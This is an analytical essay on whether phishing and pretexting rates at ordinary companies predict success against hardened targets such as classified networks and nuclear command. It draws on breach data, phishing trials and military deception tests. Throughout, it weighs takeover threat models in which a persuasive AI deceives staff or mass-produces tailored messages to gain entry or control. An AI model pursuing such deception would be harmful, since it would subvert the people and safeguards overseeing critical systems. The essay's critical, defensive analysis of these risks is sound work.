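# Do social engineering rates at ordinary companies hold for the most hardened targets?

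## The question and the terms it needs

Social engineering means deceiving or persuading a person into giving access, information or help. In phishing, the attacker sends a deceptive message to make the reader click a link, open a file or enter a password. In pretexting, the attacker invents an identity or a situation, often over the phone. For example, a caller claims to work for the IT helpdesk and asks for a login. Attackers often get into ordinary companies this way. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual review of security breaches, lists social engineering, phishing and stolen credentials among the most frequent causes, and eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR* reports that 62 percent of breaches involved some human contribution.

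Some writers on the risks of advanced AI reason that if people are the weak point of companies, they are the weak point of everything that people run. They conclude that an AI trying to take power could talk or trick its way into a classified military network, an intelligence agency or a nuclear command system (the people, procedures and communications through which a state orders and controls its nuclear forces). Whether the evidence from ordinary companies supports this conclusion is a narrower question than whether AI is dangerous. It is also easier to answer, because spies and hackers have been attacking these targets for decades.

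### The inference in steps

Few authors spell the argument out in full. Put together from its usual parts, it runs like this:

1. Attackers often breach companies through the people who work there.
2. People also run the most heavily defended organisations.
3. So attackers can breach those organisations through their people in much the same way.
4. AI systems may become far more persuasive than any human attacker.
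5. So a persuasive enough AI could enter the most heavily defended organisations too.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, comes close to this in a list of ways an AI might gain power. Under hacking, it cites an expert who said that red teams (testers with permission to attack an organisation as an adversary would) frequently get into their clients' systems, including those of banks and national energy grids. From this and a few famous attacks, it concludes that a highly capable AI could probably hack almost any system on Earth. It lists persuasion separately, saying the AI might pay people, make them true or false promises, deceive them, appeal to their morals or ideology, or blackmail them. The LessWrong post *AI can win a conflict against us* describes how an AI with superhuman persuasion might build detailed psychological models of particular people and use the models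 to deceive, defraud, argue with, intimidate and charm them.

Nobody disputes that companies fall to phishing, or that humans staff the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. The forecast about persuasive AI is open to doubt, but a sceptic can accept it and still reject the conclusion. The dispute is over the third step, which applies a finding about one group of organisations to another.

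That step can be read weakly, as saying that attackers can sometimes get into a hardened organisation through its people, or strongly, as saying that they can do so about as readily as at ordinary companies. The weak reading is surely true, since intelligence services have long recruited one another's officers. An AI planning a takeover would need something close to the strong reading, because it would have to get into particular systems when it needed them without setting off a response that ended the plan. A few successes scattered over decades, by many services against many targets, would not show that anyone could do that.

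### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group of cases, called the reference class. To estimate the chance of an outcome in a new case, a forecaster usually picks a class the case belongs to and starts from that class's rate, so a poorly chosen class makes the estimate less reliable.

Suppose that a quarter of first attempts to bake bread at home produce a loaf nobody wants to eat. (The figure is invented.) Commercial bakeries also rely on people and use much the same flour, but we shouldn't expect a quarter of their loaves to fail. Their bakers are trained and the worst ones have left, their ovens hold a steady temperature, and somebody checks each batch before delivery. We can still learn about bakeries from home baking, because bread can fail in the same ways in both places, even if it fails less often in a bakery. Dead yeast, for example,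 ruins dough in either one.

The same may hold between companies and classified networks, but their attackers also differ. An ordinary company mostly faces criminals who will move on to an easier victim, whereas a nuclear laboratory faces foreign intelligence services that want that particular laboratory and can wait years for it. A hardened organisation could therefore be much better at resisting any given attempt and still be fooled fairly often, because the attempts are better. We can't tell from the company figures which of these effects is larger.

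### What makes a target hardened

A hardened target is an organisation or system defended against a capable state, with vetted staff, isolated networks and divided authority. These measures are meant to interrupt a social engineering attempt, which *Social engineering* (2021) divides into four steps. The attacker first gathers information about the target, then develops a relationship, for example by keeping up a fake social-media profile with pictures and messages. Exploitation begins once the target trusts the attacker. The last step, execution, is the attack itself, after which the attacker breaks off contact without arousing suspicion. A phishing email follows the same order but compresses the relationship into a few lines.

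Restricting information to those who need it mainly hinders an attacker's information gathering. The Intercept's *Core Secrets* (2014), drawing on leaked NSA documents, describes a rare label, "Exceptionally Compartmented Information", for programmes that the agency disclosed only to a "very select" number of government officials. An outsider who does not know that a programme exists can hardly work out whom to approach about it. The restriction also limits what exploitation yields, since employees outside the compartment do not have the information to give away.

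Vetting makes it harder for an attacker to find a person worth cultivating. The US government used to recheck people with a clearance, which is formal permission to see classified information, only periodically, but it now vets them continuously. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency's *What is Continuous Vetting?* describes the process. Automated searches of records on foreign travel, finances, crime and similar matters produce alerts. Staff verify the alerts, investigators gather facts, and the person keeps or loses access. These alerts overlap with what a foreign intelligence officer looks for. The Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Foreign Collection Methods* (2024), a Defense Department training aid, lists drink or drugs, gambling, adultery and financial problems as weaknesses that such an officer may exploit. Vetting gives the employer a chance to find these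 weaknesses first. It does much less against plain deception, because a loyal, solvent and law-abiding employee can still believe a false email.

The system is also incomplete. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) records that DCSA retired the old periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026, and that continuous vetting covered 78 percent of the whole vetted federal workforce. The council, which oversees the reform, rated its own progress on managing risk "Poor", citing delays in improving continuous vetting. According to its earlier *FY26 Q1 Personnel Vetting QPR*, agencies had already enrolled their national security staff and the gap was among people in less sensitive posts, so the 78 percent figure is no cause for alarm about classified work.

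Counterintelligence is the effort to detect and frustrate foreign spies, and much of it consists of making staff report approaches so that spies can't build relationships with them. Recruitment is the process by which an outsider wins an insider's knowing help. An insider is anyone with authorised access, whether disloyal, deceived or careless, and one who volunteers secrets to a foreign power has not been recruited. According to the Center for Development of Security Excellence, intelligence officers first spot and assess a candidate through conversation that seems harmless, then develop the relationship in meetings that grow more private and harder for others to observe. By the time they ask for something improper, the candidate probably has an emotional tie to them. The best time to catch the attempt is therefore during the early contacts, which US rules require staff in classified work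 to report, on pain of fines or prison.

An official quoted in Air University's *Agency Protects DOD Classified Work From Adversaries* says that the agency receives 30,000 suspicious contact reports a year and identifies 4,000 or 5,000 of them as credible reports of enemy activity. Many approaches are therefore reported, but the share that goes unreported can't be worked out from these figures. Some approaches look like ordinary business, and an engineer might be pleased to get them. DCSA (2026), for example, warned in January that foreign intelligence services were using hiring and requests for expert consultation to target companies that do classified work.

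An air gap is the physical separation of a network from the internet and from less protected networks. It breaks the link between exploitation and execution, because an attacker who obtains a password by trickery may have nowhere to type it. The Intercept's *Intellipedia* (2019) reproduces a page from the US intelligence agencies' internal wiki that lists the remaining routes: planting a device by direct physical attack, using a trusted insider (who may not know it), or corrupting the supply chain. The wiki's contributors judged that the best attacks would combine several of these routes, but that each added part made success less likely, so a completed attack was unlikely. They allowed that an attacker might remotely exploit weaknesses in the guarded links between some networks of different classification, but with much less damage than a combined attack could do. These judgements were analytical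 and not based on a count of attempts.

Monitoring makes it harder to carry out an attack and to leave unnoticed afterwards. The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, describes organisations that maintain their air gaps by forbidding outside devices and running systems that detect and block intrusions. Social engineering has an advantage against monitoring because an insider using valid access looks, at least at first, like an insider doing their job.

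The last measure, the two-person rule, requires two authorised people to act together to take a sensitive step. It works against execution, and it still works after an attacker has completely won over one member of staff, because that person cannot take the step alone. Wellerstein (2018), in *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*, quotes the US Air Force as saying the rule is meant to ensure that nobody acting alone can do anything incorrect or unauthorised to a nuclear weapon or its critical components. Missile silos also enforce the rule in hardware. The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule* gives the example of two keys set too far apart for one person to turn both in the short time allowed.

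A second person who only stood there would add little, so the U.S. Air Force's *AFI 91-104* requires every team member to hold a certificate of reliability, know the task's safety and security requirements, and be able to detect a wrong or unauthorised act promptly. It also treats the opportunity for a lone person to tamper with a weapon as a violation, even if nobody touches anything. The rule is weak against errors that both people share. If two officers believe the same forged instruction, each will think the other is acting correctly.

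### Response, entry, theft and control

Arguments about social engineering often switch between outcomes that differ greatly in seriousness. At an electricity company, for example, a first response is a staff member reacting to the stranger's approach, such as a clerk answering a message or clicking on a link. Entry is access to a system or its information, such as being able to reach the company's office network. Theft of information is copying the customer files or the maps of the grid. Control is being able to make the grid do what the intruder wants, such as cutting off a city.

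These outcomes do not form a strict ladder. An employee with valid access can steal files without any outsider entering, and a deceived operator can carry out an intruder's wishes by hand, which gives the intruder a kind of control with no entry at all. But where an attack does run from a message through a network to a machine, the probabilities multiply:

P(control) = P(response) × P(entry, given a response) × P(control, given entry)

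In an invented example, if 30 percent of staff respond, half of the responses lead to entry, and 2 percent of entries lead to control, then 0.3 percent of attempts achieve control. Quoting the 30 percent as the risk to the grid would overstate it a hundredfold.

Repeated attempts, by contrast, improve an attacker's odds. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of entry, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be more than 99 percent. But attempts are not independent where staff report strange messages, because the first failure can warn everyone about the next attempt. How much an attacker gains from persistence therefore depends a good deal on how well the reporting works.

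The US Department of Defense distinguishes entry from control. Its current instruction on the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), defines "unauthorized access" as getting physically close enough to a weapon to have a chance of tampering with it. "Deliberate unauthorized use" covers acts such as arming or launching a weapon without approval from the proper command authority. The instruction has separate standards for preventing each. For an AI takeover, control is usually the outcome that matters, although theft might be enough at some targets, such as AI companies.

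### Two opposing presumptions

People come to this question with one of two starting points, and both are reasonable.

The first view is that people are the same everywhere. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on AI risk, that "Human beings are not secure systems" (quoted in Reason's *Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*). Hardened organisations hire from the same population as everyone else. Their staff get tired, like to be helpful and defer to superiors, and a clearance certifies that they are trustworthy, not that they are hard to fool. Defenders of this view don't need to name the trick that would work, just as an amateur chess player should expect to lose to Magnus Carlsen without knowing how he will defeat their favourite opening.

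This argument has considerable merit, but Bostrom was discussing an AI confined to a "box" and talking to handlers who have to listen to it. A missile officer does not have to take an AI's calls. The chess comparison also assumes that both sides start with a full set of pieces. Air gaps and two-person rules remove pieces from the attacker's side, and even Carlsen loses to a decent amateur if he starts with enough pieces missing. Whether the measures at a given site handicap an attacker slightly or severely has to be established by examining that site.

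The opposing presumption is that the designers of hardened organisations have already assumed that people fail. On this view, their procedures exist because a missile officer or an intelligence analyst can be deceived. The Department of Defense requires continuous evaluation of the people who work with nuclear weapons and calls for layers of protection, from security and procedures to the design of the weapon. It also separates some kinds of knowledge from access by barring staff cleared for information on how someone might cause an unauthorised detonation from serving on a two-person team with access to a weapon. It defines "prevent" as minimising the possibility of an event and adds that the word "does not imply absolute assurance".

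That is evidence of what organisations intend, but they do not always follow their own instructions. Layers can also fail together if the same administrator manages several of them or everyone on shift is deceived by the same false belief. The two-person rule also has an exception. Wellerstein notes that the Air Force permits a breach when an emergency immediately threatens the safety of personnel or the security of a weapon. War-plan exercises do not count as emergencies, but in a real emergency someone on the spot has to decide whether the exception applies, so the system again depends on a person's judgement.

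## What the figures from ordinary companies measure

Most of the figures people quote about social engineering at companies come from collections of discovered breaches. Verizon's annual report is a useful example because it explains how the incidents are counted. The 2026 edition covers more than 31,000 security incidents from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. Over 22,000 of them were breaches, meaning that someone unauthorised is known to have obtained data, whether or not they gained control of anything.

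Almost a hundred organisations supply the cases. According to Verizon, they include law enforcement agencies, forensic firms, law firms and cyber insurers. Verizon adds its own investigations, publicly disclosed incidents and bulk data on large extortion and espionage campaigns. A case therefore enters the sample only if someone noticed it and a contributor heard about it. Verizon acknowledges that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to be included than classified ones. Hardened targets are probably scarce among the 22,000 cases, however often they are actually breached.

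### Shares of known breaches

The 62 percent of breaches that Verizon attributes to the "human element" include many kinds of breach besides those in which an attacker deceived somebody. A clerk who sends a file to the wrong address counts, even though no attacker was involved. DomainTools (2025), a security company that contributes data to Verizon's report, reproduces the breakdown from the previous edition, when the total was 60 percent. Attackers misused login credentials in 32 percent of breaches and manipulated a person through phishing, pretexting or similar means in 23 percent. Staff made errors in 14 percent and interacted with malware in 7 percent. The parts add up to more than 60 because one breach can involve several of them.

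Verizon puts the human element in public administration at 69 percent, but this does not necessarily mean that officials are easier to fool than company staff. The same pages describe an unusually high rate of internal incidents in that sector, which Verizon attributes largely to errors, especially misdelivered correspondence.

The figures for how attackers first got in are more relevant to the question. They cover about 20,000 breaches, leaving out those that began with an error or with an insider's misuse of access. Attackers got in through software flaws in 31 percent of these breaches, up from 20 percent a year earlier, and flaws are now the most common way in. Phishing was the way in for 16 percent, credential abuse for 13 percent and pretexting for 6 percent. Phishing and pretexting together therefore accounted for roughly a fifth of the breaches, about a third of what the 62 percent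 figure might suggest.

The share of breaches that began with credential abuse fell from 22 percent to 13 percent in a year, but it would have fallen only to 16 percent if Verizon had not started tracking pretexting separately. Credential abuse also appears at some stage of 39 percent of the breaches, often after an attacker has entered by another route, and employees may have given up some of the abused passwords to phishing pages.

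Most attackers in the sample are criminals seeking money, and state-affiliated attackers appear in only about 15 percent of breaches. The spies among them are a better guide to hardened targets, and they seem to exploit software flaws more often than the criminals do. DomainTools reports that in the 2025 edition, attackers got in through a software flaw in around 70 percent of breaches with an espionage motive. That is some evidence that people are not always the weak point, although one flaw exploited at hundreds of companies counts as hundreds of breaches.

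### The missing count of attempts

None of these percentages is the chance that an attempt succeeds. Ransomware (malware that locks or steals data so that criminals can demand payment) was present in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's report. Tony Martin-Vegue, a specialist in cyber risk, warns in an appendix that this doesn't give an organisation a 48 percent chance of being hit. The data exclude failed attacks, and they include a successful one only if someone noticed it and the case met Verizon's standards and reached a contributor.

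For phishing, the difference comes down to two fractions:

Share of breaches = breaches that began with phishing ÷ all breaches

Success rate = breaches that began with phishing ÷ all phishing attempts

Verizon's cases can be used to calculate the share of breaches that began with phishing, but not the share of phishing attempts that succeeded, because they don't include the total number of attempts. Suppose that 16 out of 100 breaches began with phishing. Verizon would report 16 percent whether attackers made 160 attempts and succeeded one time in ten, or made 1.6 million and succeeded one time in 100,000.

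A share can also change when nothing about people has changed. Suppose 31 of those 100 breaches began with software flaws. If every company fixed its software and the attackers gave up on those 31, phishing would account for 16 of the remaining 69 breaches, or 23 percent, up from 16 percent. A hardened organisation with excellent software could therefore have very few breaches, but a very high share of them through people.

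Verizon's report infers a little too much from phishing's share of breaches when it discusses AI. Verizon obtained data from Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, on 793 malicious users Anthropic had caught between March 2025 and February 2026. Phishing made up 44 percent of the techniques for getting into a system that these users sought AI help with. Yet phishing's share of breaches has barely moved in recent years, and the report suggests that AI may not be raising phishing's success rate. That may be right, but a steady share can't establish it. If AI made phishing and software attacks more successful in the same proportion, the share would stay the same while the number of victims rose. The breach data also stop in October 2025, before most of the growth in AI-assisted hacking that Verizon describes seeing in early 2026.

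Nobody has a full count of attempts, but it is certainly enormous. Verizon's breakdown of email attacks that security filters blocked draws on about 3.7 billion records, of which 80 percent were plain phishing. Its main sample contains roughly 3,200 breaches that began with phishing. Dividing one figure by the other would not give a success rate, since they come from different organisations and the filters had already stopped the blocked emails, but the gap gives an idea of how many attempts fail for each recorded success. HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025) reports that UC San Diego Health, a hospital system with some 23,000 employees, receives about 30 million emails a month and blocks half of them. Even if its filter were 99.9 percent effective, around 15,000 potentially malicious messages a month could still reach staff.

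### Trials that count every email

Phishing simulations provide a proper denominator. In these tests, an organisation sends its own staff fake phishing emails and measures how many do something unsafe, such as opening an attachment or entering a password (*Content, Nudges and Incentives*, 2024).

Verizon gathered the results of 8,395 email campaigns of this sort and found a median click rate of 1.4 percent. In 35 phone campaigns, conducted by voice or text message, the median was close to 2 percent. Verizon's press release for the report, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), describes this difference as the success of mobile social engineering being "up 40%". The 40 percent is the gap between phones and email, not a rise over time, and 35 campaigns are too few to estimate the gap reliably.

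UC San Diego Health has produced much more detailed evidence. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analyses simulated phishing emails that the hospital system sent to 19,789 full-time employees in eight monthly rounds in 2023. The employees included doctors, nurses, and finance, human resources and IT staff. Each person received one email per round, drawn from a set of ten, and failed by clicking the link.

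The hospital system randomly assigned its employees to five groups of about 3,950. In four groups, anyone who clicked landed on a training page. The pages differed in whether the reader had to answer questions and whether the advice was about the specific email they had fallen for. In the fifth group, the control, anyone who clicked saw only an error message. Within each group, staff received the emails in one of four orders. This design allowed the researchers to separate the effect of the training from how easy or difficult the emails were, which was not possible in earlier studies without a control group.

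The choice of email mattered most. A message about an Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8 percent of its recipients, while one about the employer's vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8 percent, about seventeen times as many. There is therefore no single click rate for these employees, let alone for employees in general. Verizon's median of 1.4 percent may be low partly because many test emails are dull, and a capable attacker would not choose a dull one.

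Persistence mattered too. In the first month 9.7 percent of staff clicked, but by the end of the eighth month 56 percent had clicked at least once. About a quarter had clicked at least twice, and one person failed every test. Ho and colleagues conclude that, given time and effort, attackers could probably fool a large fraction of an organisation's employees. This is strong evidence that people are fallible everywhere, because those who clicked were a majority of a large professional workforce, not a careless minority.

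Training did little to change this. Trained staff failed 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a real but small difference. Employees' likelihood of clicking was not significantly related to how recently they had completed their compulsory annual security course. One reason is that people hardly looked at the training pages. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 percent of them. Those who finished an interactive session were 19 percent less likely to fail later than those who left one unfinished, although people who finish may be more careful to begin with.

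*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier trial with worse results for training. The researchers sent test phishing emails to staff at a large company and showed a training page to half of those who clicked. The trial covered 14,000 employees over 15 months, according to Ho and colleagues. In the half that received training, 801 people clicked on two or more of the emails, against 647 in the other half. There is very little evidence that this sort of training makes people hard to deceive. Separate trials on military staff would be needed to show whether military training and discipline do better.

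The San Diego figures measure how often employees responded to the test emails, though, and a response doesn't by itself let an attacker in. The hospital system had configured its filters to let the emails through. In two of the months, it made a mistake in the settings for one group of control employees, and Microsoft's email service quarantined nearly all of the test messages to them. This wasn't a planned test of the filters, and real attackers design their messages to get past such systems, but it suggests that ordinary filtering would have stopped many of the emails that employees fell for. Clicking a link also doesn't give an attacker a password, and a password may not be enough where the login requires a second proof of identity.

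### How many businesses suffer attacks in a year

The British government measures the share of organisations that notice an attack in a year. The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), is based on interviews with a random sample of 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. Because the sample includes businesses that had no incidents, it can give a yearly rate, which a collection of breaches cannot.

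In the survey, 43 percent of businesses had identified a breach or attack in the previous twelve months, and 38 percent had identified phishing. Among large businesses, those with at least 250 employees, 69 percent had identified a breach or attack. These figures include many incidents that did no harm. Only 19 percent of the businesses that identified one, or about 8 percent of all businesses, reported any negative outcome. The median reported cost of a business's most disruptive incident was zero.

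DSIT also estimates that 18 percent of all businesses were victims of a phishing crime, as defined by the law and the official counting rules. Only 8 percent had a negative outcome, so most of these victims cannot have noticed any damage. Crimes that did not involve phishing affected only 3 percent of businesses. Phishing is thus by far the most common problem that British businesses report, though usually a minor one.

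Businesses in the survey can only report attacks they have detected, so the true prevalence may be higher, and they are most likely to miss skilled intruders. The yearly rate also combines how often attackers try with how often they succeed. Large businesses may report more attacks than small ones because they have more employees to write to, because criminals expect more money from them, or because they are better at detecting attacks. None of these reasons would mean that their staff are easier to fool. DSIT excludes public-sector bodies outside education, so the survey can't be used to estimate a yearly rate for a ministry, let alone an intelligence agency.

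### Why a low success rate can be enough

A short formula gives the benefit of repeated attempts. Let p be the chance that a single attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is then 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others, the chance that all n of them fail is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)^n. In every other case at least one attempt has succeeded, so:

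P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an attacker emails all 500 employees of a company and each has a 2 percent chance of clicking. The chance that nobody clicks is 0.98^500, or about 0.00004, so the chance of at least one click is above 99.99 percent. On average, the attacker can expect ten clicks. Even 35 emails would give a slightly better than even chance of at least one click.

| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 500 attempts |
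|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1 percent | 5 percent | 39 percent |
| 2 percent | 18 percent | 64 percent | over 99.99 percent |
| 10 percent | 65 percent | over 99 percent | over 99.99 percent |

This arithmetic is the best argument for expecting every large organisation to be compromised sooner or later. Halving the click rate to 1 percent would be a much larger improvement than the San Diego trial found, yet the attacker would still have a better than 99 percent chance of getting at least one click. An AI that could write 500 convincing personal messages as easily as one would be well placed to exploit this.

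The San Diego results allow a rough check on the formula. The failure rate averaged about 12.7 percent across all the emails the hospital system sent, and each employee received about seven and a half emails. If the attempts had been independent and everyone equally easy to fool, about 64 percent of staff would have clicked at least once, but only 56 percent did. Some people are evidently warier than others, or become so, and repeated attempts on them succeed less often than the formula predicts. But the error is modest, and it does not change the conclusion about the company with 500 employees.

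A bigger difficulty is that copies of one email are not independent attempts. A filter that recognises the message may remove all 500 copies at once, in which case the attacker has in effect made one attempt. If a filter blocked nine in ten such mailings entirely, the chance of at least one click would be about 10 percent per mailing, however many employees were on the list. The result also depends on what counts as success. If only one click in twenty led to entry, p would fall from 2 percent to 0.1 percent, and the chance of entry over 500 independent attempts would be 39 percent.

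The calculation also assumes that deceiving any one employee is enough. That is often reasonable for a criminal attacking a company, who can start from a receptionist's computer and look for a way into more valuable systems. It is much less reasonable if the attacker needs one of three particular administrators, or two particular officers at the same time, and the formula then has to change. With three administrators at 2 percent each, the chance of deceiving at least one is about 6 percent.

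Failed attempts also do the attacker no harm in this model. That is nearly true for a criminal gang, since an ignored email costs almost nothing to send. But an intelligence service that approaches the wrong person may expose an officer or reveal what it is looking for, and an AI planning a takeover might give itself away. Such attackers would have to choose their attempts carefully, so n might be closer to five than to 500.

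Finally, the formula assumes that no one reports the attack. According to Verizon's 2025 edition, as quoted by DomainTools, about 5 percent of users ordinarily reported phishing emails, compared with 21 percent of those with more recent training. The same training had only a slight effect on clicking. Ho and colleagues recorded clicks but not reports, so their trial may have missed the main benefit of training.

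Sending a suspicious email to more people also helps the defender, because it makes a report more likely. If 2 percent of recipients click and 5 percent report the email, at least one report among 500 people is even more certain than a click. The outcome then depends on which comes first and how fast the security staff react. If employees opened the email one after another, and the staff could delete every unread copy the moment a report arrived, the chance of a click before the first report would be 2 ÷ (2 + 5), or 29 percent. With 21 percent reporting, it would be 9 percent. No real security team is that quick, and several people may click while it is still reading the first report. A report may not matter to an attacker who needs only a few minutes inside the network, but it makes the task much harder for one who needs weeks there without anybody looking for them.

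## Deception tests on military staff and commands

Researchers seem to have published far fewer phishing trials on soldiers than on office workers, and the military trials are hard to compare with the company ones because each used its own emails. The choice of email mattered so much in the San Diego hospital trial that even a large gap between soldiers and clerks could come entirely from differences between the emails. To show that military staff respond less often, researchers would have to send both groups the same email or find a gap too large for those differences to explain.

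### The West Point emails

In spring 2004 Aaron Ferguson, a visiting professor from the NSA, sent a fake email to 512 of the about 4,200 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers. He describes the exercise in EDUCAUSE's *Fostering E-Mail Security Awareness*. He picked the cadets at random, four from each year group in each of the academy's 32 companies. Writing as a Colonel Robert Melville, with an office on the seventh floor of Washington Hall, he told them there was a problem with their grade report and asked them to click a link to check it. The academy's address book listed no such colonel, and the hall, which cadets visit fairly often, has no seventh floor.

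Ferguson had predicted that at least 75 percent would click. 80 percent did, including 90 percent of the freshmen, who had already had four hours of computer security lessons. Route Fifty's *Education is best defense for targeted phishing, CISOs say* (2005) reports the same rate but gives the number of recipients as 400, which appears to be the number of clicks.

No email in the San Diego trial came close to 80 percent, and military discipline probably made the cadets easier to fool. Ferguson writes that cadets treat any email from a colonel as an order to act on, whatever the reason for it, and he designed the message to exploit this. One cadet said afterwards that the email had looked suspicious but must be legitimate because it came from an Army colonel. Armies have good reasons to train people to obey promptly, but this training also helps attackers who can impersonate a colonel.

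The 80 percent figure is still a poor estimate for military staff in general, and Ferguson warns against extrapolating from the exercise. Cadets are undergraduates, and the email reached them three weeks before the end of the semester, when grades were on their minds. By coincidence, the commandant had told the seniors three days earlier to come in and check their grade reports. Ferguson doubts this mattered much, because sophomores and juniors, who had not heard from the commandant, clicked about as often as the seniors.

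The academy repeated the exercise on nearly all of its students, emailing 4,118 cadets in September 2004 and 4,136 in November 2005, according to Dodge and Ferguson's *Using Phishing for User Email Security Awareness*. Some emails asked cadets to click a link, some to open an attachment, and some to enter their social security number on a web form. A fourth kind, which offered a download, failed for technical reasons. The 2004 exercise took place before that year's security training, and the 2005 exercise took place within two weeks after that year's training. Dodge and Ferguson saw little sign that the training had helped, but they wanted more data before drawing a conclusion. Cadets who took part in both years became more careful with links and attachments but kept giving away personal information. Most of those who failed said they had found the emails odd but responded anyway.

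The time of year is a better explanation for the very high failure rate in the original test than the small sample Dodge and Ferguson cite, since a cadet has much less reason to worry about a grade report in September. The sample size is unlikely to be the main reason, because chance would normally shift the rate in a random sample of 512 by no more than three or four percentage points.

A test at Little Rock Air Force Base supports the same conclusion. A man who had spent a year teaching network users about common threats sent a forged email to 435 of them, a mix of military staff, civilians and contractors. The base's security tools disabled the link and added a warning that the message might be phishing. The base's *Don't take the bait* reports that he still found it easy to dupe people.

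### Invented people on social media

Two other tests used social media to build a relationship with the target first.

In December 2009 and January 2010 Thomas Ryan, a security specialist, posed online as a woman called Robin Sage. Black Hat's *Getting In Bed With Robin Sage* (2010), a summary of his talk at a security conference that July, calls the identity "blatantly false". Ryan gave her made-up credentials, signed her up to social networks and mailing lists, and studied how far people trusted her because of her sex, job, education and existing contacts. She claimed to work in military intelligence, and Dark Reading's *Black Hat USA 2010* (2010) reports that the profile duped military intelligence staff and computer security professionals.

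Wikipedia's *Robin Sage* gives a fuller but second-hand account. Almost everyone Ryan befriended worked for the US military, the government or companies. Through them he gained access to email addresses and bank accounts. He also used soldiers' photos and the connections between people to locate secret military units. Contacts sent Sage private documents to review and invited her to speak at conferences.

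These results can't be turned into a response rate, because they cover only people who accepted Sage's requests, and nobody has reported how many ignored or declined them. According to Wikipedia, the CIA and the FBI were among the few organisations whose staff did not befriend Sage. That may reflect better discipline, or Ryan may have made little effort to reach them. Some people saw through the profile and warned others, but nobody issued a central warning, and users went on connecting with her.

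The second test targeted soldiers during a national military exercise in 2018, when researchers from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga joined the red team. *The Current Digital Arena and Its Risks to Serving Military Personnel* (Bay and Biteniece, 2019) describes the setting only as an allied country. The Economist's *Preparing for conflicts by cyber-means* (2019) identifies it as Latvia, which had mobilised more than 10,000 people that August for its largest exercise ever.

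The researchers spent three to four weeks preparing accounts, messages and persuasion tactics. They then set up Facebook pages about the exercise as bait, impersonated real members of the armed forces, and drew soldiers into closed groups. They branched out from the members of those groups by searching public sources, following the soldiers' accounts and writing to them directly. They identified every member of certain units, located several battalions and followed troop movements. They obtained phone numbers, email addresses and pictures of equipment from every participant they tried social engineering on.

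Bay and Biteniece report a 100 percent success rate but don't state how many soldiers they approached, and they began with people who had already joined a group run by strangers. Press reports also conflict on how many soldiers were identified. Military Periscope (2019) gives 150, while The Economist gives about 10 percent of those involved, which would be roughly a thousand. Neither figure is a count of people who were deceived, since a soldier can be identified from a public profile without answering a message.

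The most serious result was that Bay and Biteniece report inducing "undesirable behaviour" in soldiers. They wanted to know whether they could get soldiers to leave their positions or neglect their duties, and The Economist reports that they could make a soldier leave his post against orders. This is a small case of control without entry. But the researchers withheld their exact methods and success rate for security reasons, so the public doesn't know whether this happened once or many times.

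The defences worked in part. Within two hours, Facebook suspended pages that posed as the official armed forces page, and it shut down the bait pages after two weeks, once someone had reported them. The armed forces reported several of the fake profiles and pages and circulated one warning. But the closed groups and two of the five false profiles survived. An exercise lasting days gives the defenders little time to respond, and a real operation could replace lost profiles more quickly than this team did. The team spent weeks preparing accounts, researching people and writing tailored messages, and AI systems can now do much of that work cheaply.

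### The attack on Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee does classified and unclassified research for the US Department of Energy. On 7 April 2011 its staff began to receive emails that appeared to come from the benefits department, with a link for more information. This was a real attack, and the laboratory counted how many people received the emails and how many clicks followed, numbers that victims seldom publish.

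Reports differ slightly on how many of the emails the laboratory received. Route Fifty (2011) quotes Barbara Penland, a laboratory spokeswoman, as saying over 500, while Dark Reading's *Phishing Attack Hits Oak Ridge National Laboratory* quotes her as saying over 570. Rashid (2011), in *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Breached by Phishing Email, IE Exploit*, relays figures from Wired of about 530 recipients and 57 clicks. By those figures, about 11 percent of recipients clicked, close to the average of 12.7 percent for hospital staff in San Diego, although the emails were different and the laboratory figures do not separate people with clearances from everyone else.

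The link led to a website that exploited a flaw in Internet Explorer. SC Magazine's *Department of Energy-funded lab silenced by APT attack* reports that malware got onto two machines, equal to 3.5 percent of the 57 clicks and about 0.4 percent of the 530 emails. Those two infections were enough to disrupt the laboratory. Administrators later found other infected machines, and on 15 April they cut the laboratory off from the internet. Four days later staff had their email back, without attachments, but still no internet access.

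The attackers reached the business and email networks but did not compromise the supercomputers. Penland told Dark Reading that they took less than a gigabyte of data and did not touch the classified networks, which have no connection to the public internet. The laboratory's deputy director put the loss at a few megabytes.

At Oak Ridge, a click on an ordinary office computer did not by itself put an outsider on a classified network. But nobody has shown that the attackers tried to cross the air gap, so the case doesn't establish that the gap stopped them. Penland said the malware was looking for technical information, and the attackers may have been content with what was on the business network.

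An earlier attack on the same laboratory, in 2007, had a much lower response rate. ABC News' *Hackers Launch Cyberattack on Federal Labs* reports that thieves made about 1,100 attempts using seven different phishing emails, one of them announcing a scientific conference. About 11 employees opened an attachment. If each attempt was one email, that is 1 percent, a tenth of the 2011 rate. Like the 2011 attack, this one still ended in theft. CRN's *Cyber Thieves Attack Oak Ridge Lab* reports that the thieves got into an unclassified database with the social security numbers and birth dates of people who visited the laboratory between 1990 and 2004.

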